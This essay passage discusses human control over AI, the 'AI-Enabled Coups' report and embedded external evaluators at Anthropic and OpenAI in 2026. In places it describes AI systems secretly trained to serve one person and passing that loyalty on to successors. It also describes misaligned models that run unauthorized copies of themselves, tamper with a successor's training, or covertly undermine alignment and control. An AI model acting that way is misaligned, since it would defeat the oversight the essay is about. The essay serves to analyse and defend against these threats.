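A group's ability to choose goals can fail in several ways. The group may be unable to decide anything together, which is roughly what Sutton says about humanity. It may keep pursuing goals it can't reach, or it may give up after the first failure. A country that gave up on governing AI because one bill had failed would have lost some control in this sense, even if no AI had done anything.

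A fatalist could reply that if nobody can stop superintelligence, stopping it was never a plausibly attainable goal, and giving up that goal is just realistic. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about what governments and companies can do. The definition can't provide that evidence, but it does show why the answer matters before any superintelligence exists.

The definition is partly favourable to handover. Chin and colleagues don't think humans must control AI directly, as long as people can still choose and achieve what they care about. An AI that carried out people's wishes and let them change those wishes could leave them in control. But a permanent handover would fail the first requirement if people could no longer change direction, however well the AI served their original goals.

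### Making coups harder

Some people with this preference fear powerful people, and some researchers have worked on reducing that threat as well as explaining the preference or warning about it. Tom Davidson, who argued that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, has also worked on preventing human takeover. In 2025 he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

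The report starts from the fact that a coup needs soldiers and officials to go along with it, and that AI could replace many of them. It describes three dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve one person while they appear to serve everyone, and those systems might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. A few people inside a company or government could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

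Many of the remedies are rules for AI companies. Companies would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and let outside experts examine the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Better security would make it harder to tamper with a model or steal a version that lacks safeguards. Companies would disclose what their systems can do, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. Governments would require these measures and set rules for their own use of AI, especially in the armed forces and the police.

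A pessimist will object that these safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A president who wanted to seize power could repeal the rules, and a chief executive could order engineers to ignore them. To address this, Davidson and his co-authors propose that companies, officials and outside experts watch one another, so that the public doesn't have to trust any of them completely.

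If a plot has to get past three checks that each fail half the time, it succeeds one time in eight when the checks fail independently, but half the time when the same people control all three, so that they fail together. So even someone with a low opinion of every institution can gain a lot from having several, provided they are independent.

Another difficulty with training AI to refuse is that the AI has to judge what counts as a coup. If a president declares an emergency and the courts call it illegal, an AI that refuses the president's orders has taken a side. This gives it a small part of the role Alexander's Kemalist AI would have. But refusing is much safer than intervening, because an AI that only withholds its help can't install a government of its own.

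### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model could already have run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tampered with its successor's training. Safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can judge those by testing the model alone. Apollo Research says tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in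 development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

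Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that power matters. METR had set out to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

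This is a reasonable concern, since evidence about how to accelerate AI research could make the race worse. METR was also able to say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed and whether its conclusions depended on them. But readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that they shouldn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor in the same way, so the comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than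 it is.

### OpenAI's narrower version

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with a more limited task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly undermine attempts to align or control them, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

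Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest trial-and-error training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

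Under the terms he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. The public could therefore learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something without learning what an employee had warned about.

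Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence companies' decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators notice and report 60% of serious problems and the company fixes half of those, or 30% of the total. If better access let evaluators notice 80%, the company would fix 40%. If access stayed the same but the law required the company to fix every reported problem, it would fix 60%.

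### Do these measures answer the complaint?

Evaluators can help most with people who think companies are careless or tempted to hide bad news. They give the public a source of information other than the company, and governments would need that information to write sensible rules. They may also weaken fatalism a little, because companies that were long said to be incapable of restraint let outsiders evaluate them before any law required it.

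They do much less for someone who fears what company leaders would do with an obedient superintelligence. Apollo will investigate whether models work against their developers' intentions. If its work helps OpenAI fix the problem, OpenAI will have AI that does what OpenAI wants. The LessWrong commenter who would rather die than live under a corrupt elite with such an AI might think that would make things worse.

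However, the same access to training data, code and unfinished models also puts evaluators in a good position to look for the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Evaluators could check whether a model would help its own company's chief executive break the law, as well as whether it would disobey him. This would reassure a pessimist only if the chief executive had no power to remove the evaluators and they could report what they found to someone with the power to stop him.

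Giving evaluators those powers would require a law, so the pessimist would have to trust a legislature to pass it and courts to enforce it. But passing and enforcing such a law is much easier than governing well for centuries. A government that is wasteful and often wrong can still require companies to admit inspectors, as many governments do with banks and nuclear plants. Someone who expects the government itself to stage the coup has less reason to be confident, and would want evaluators inside the army's AI projects too.
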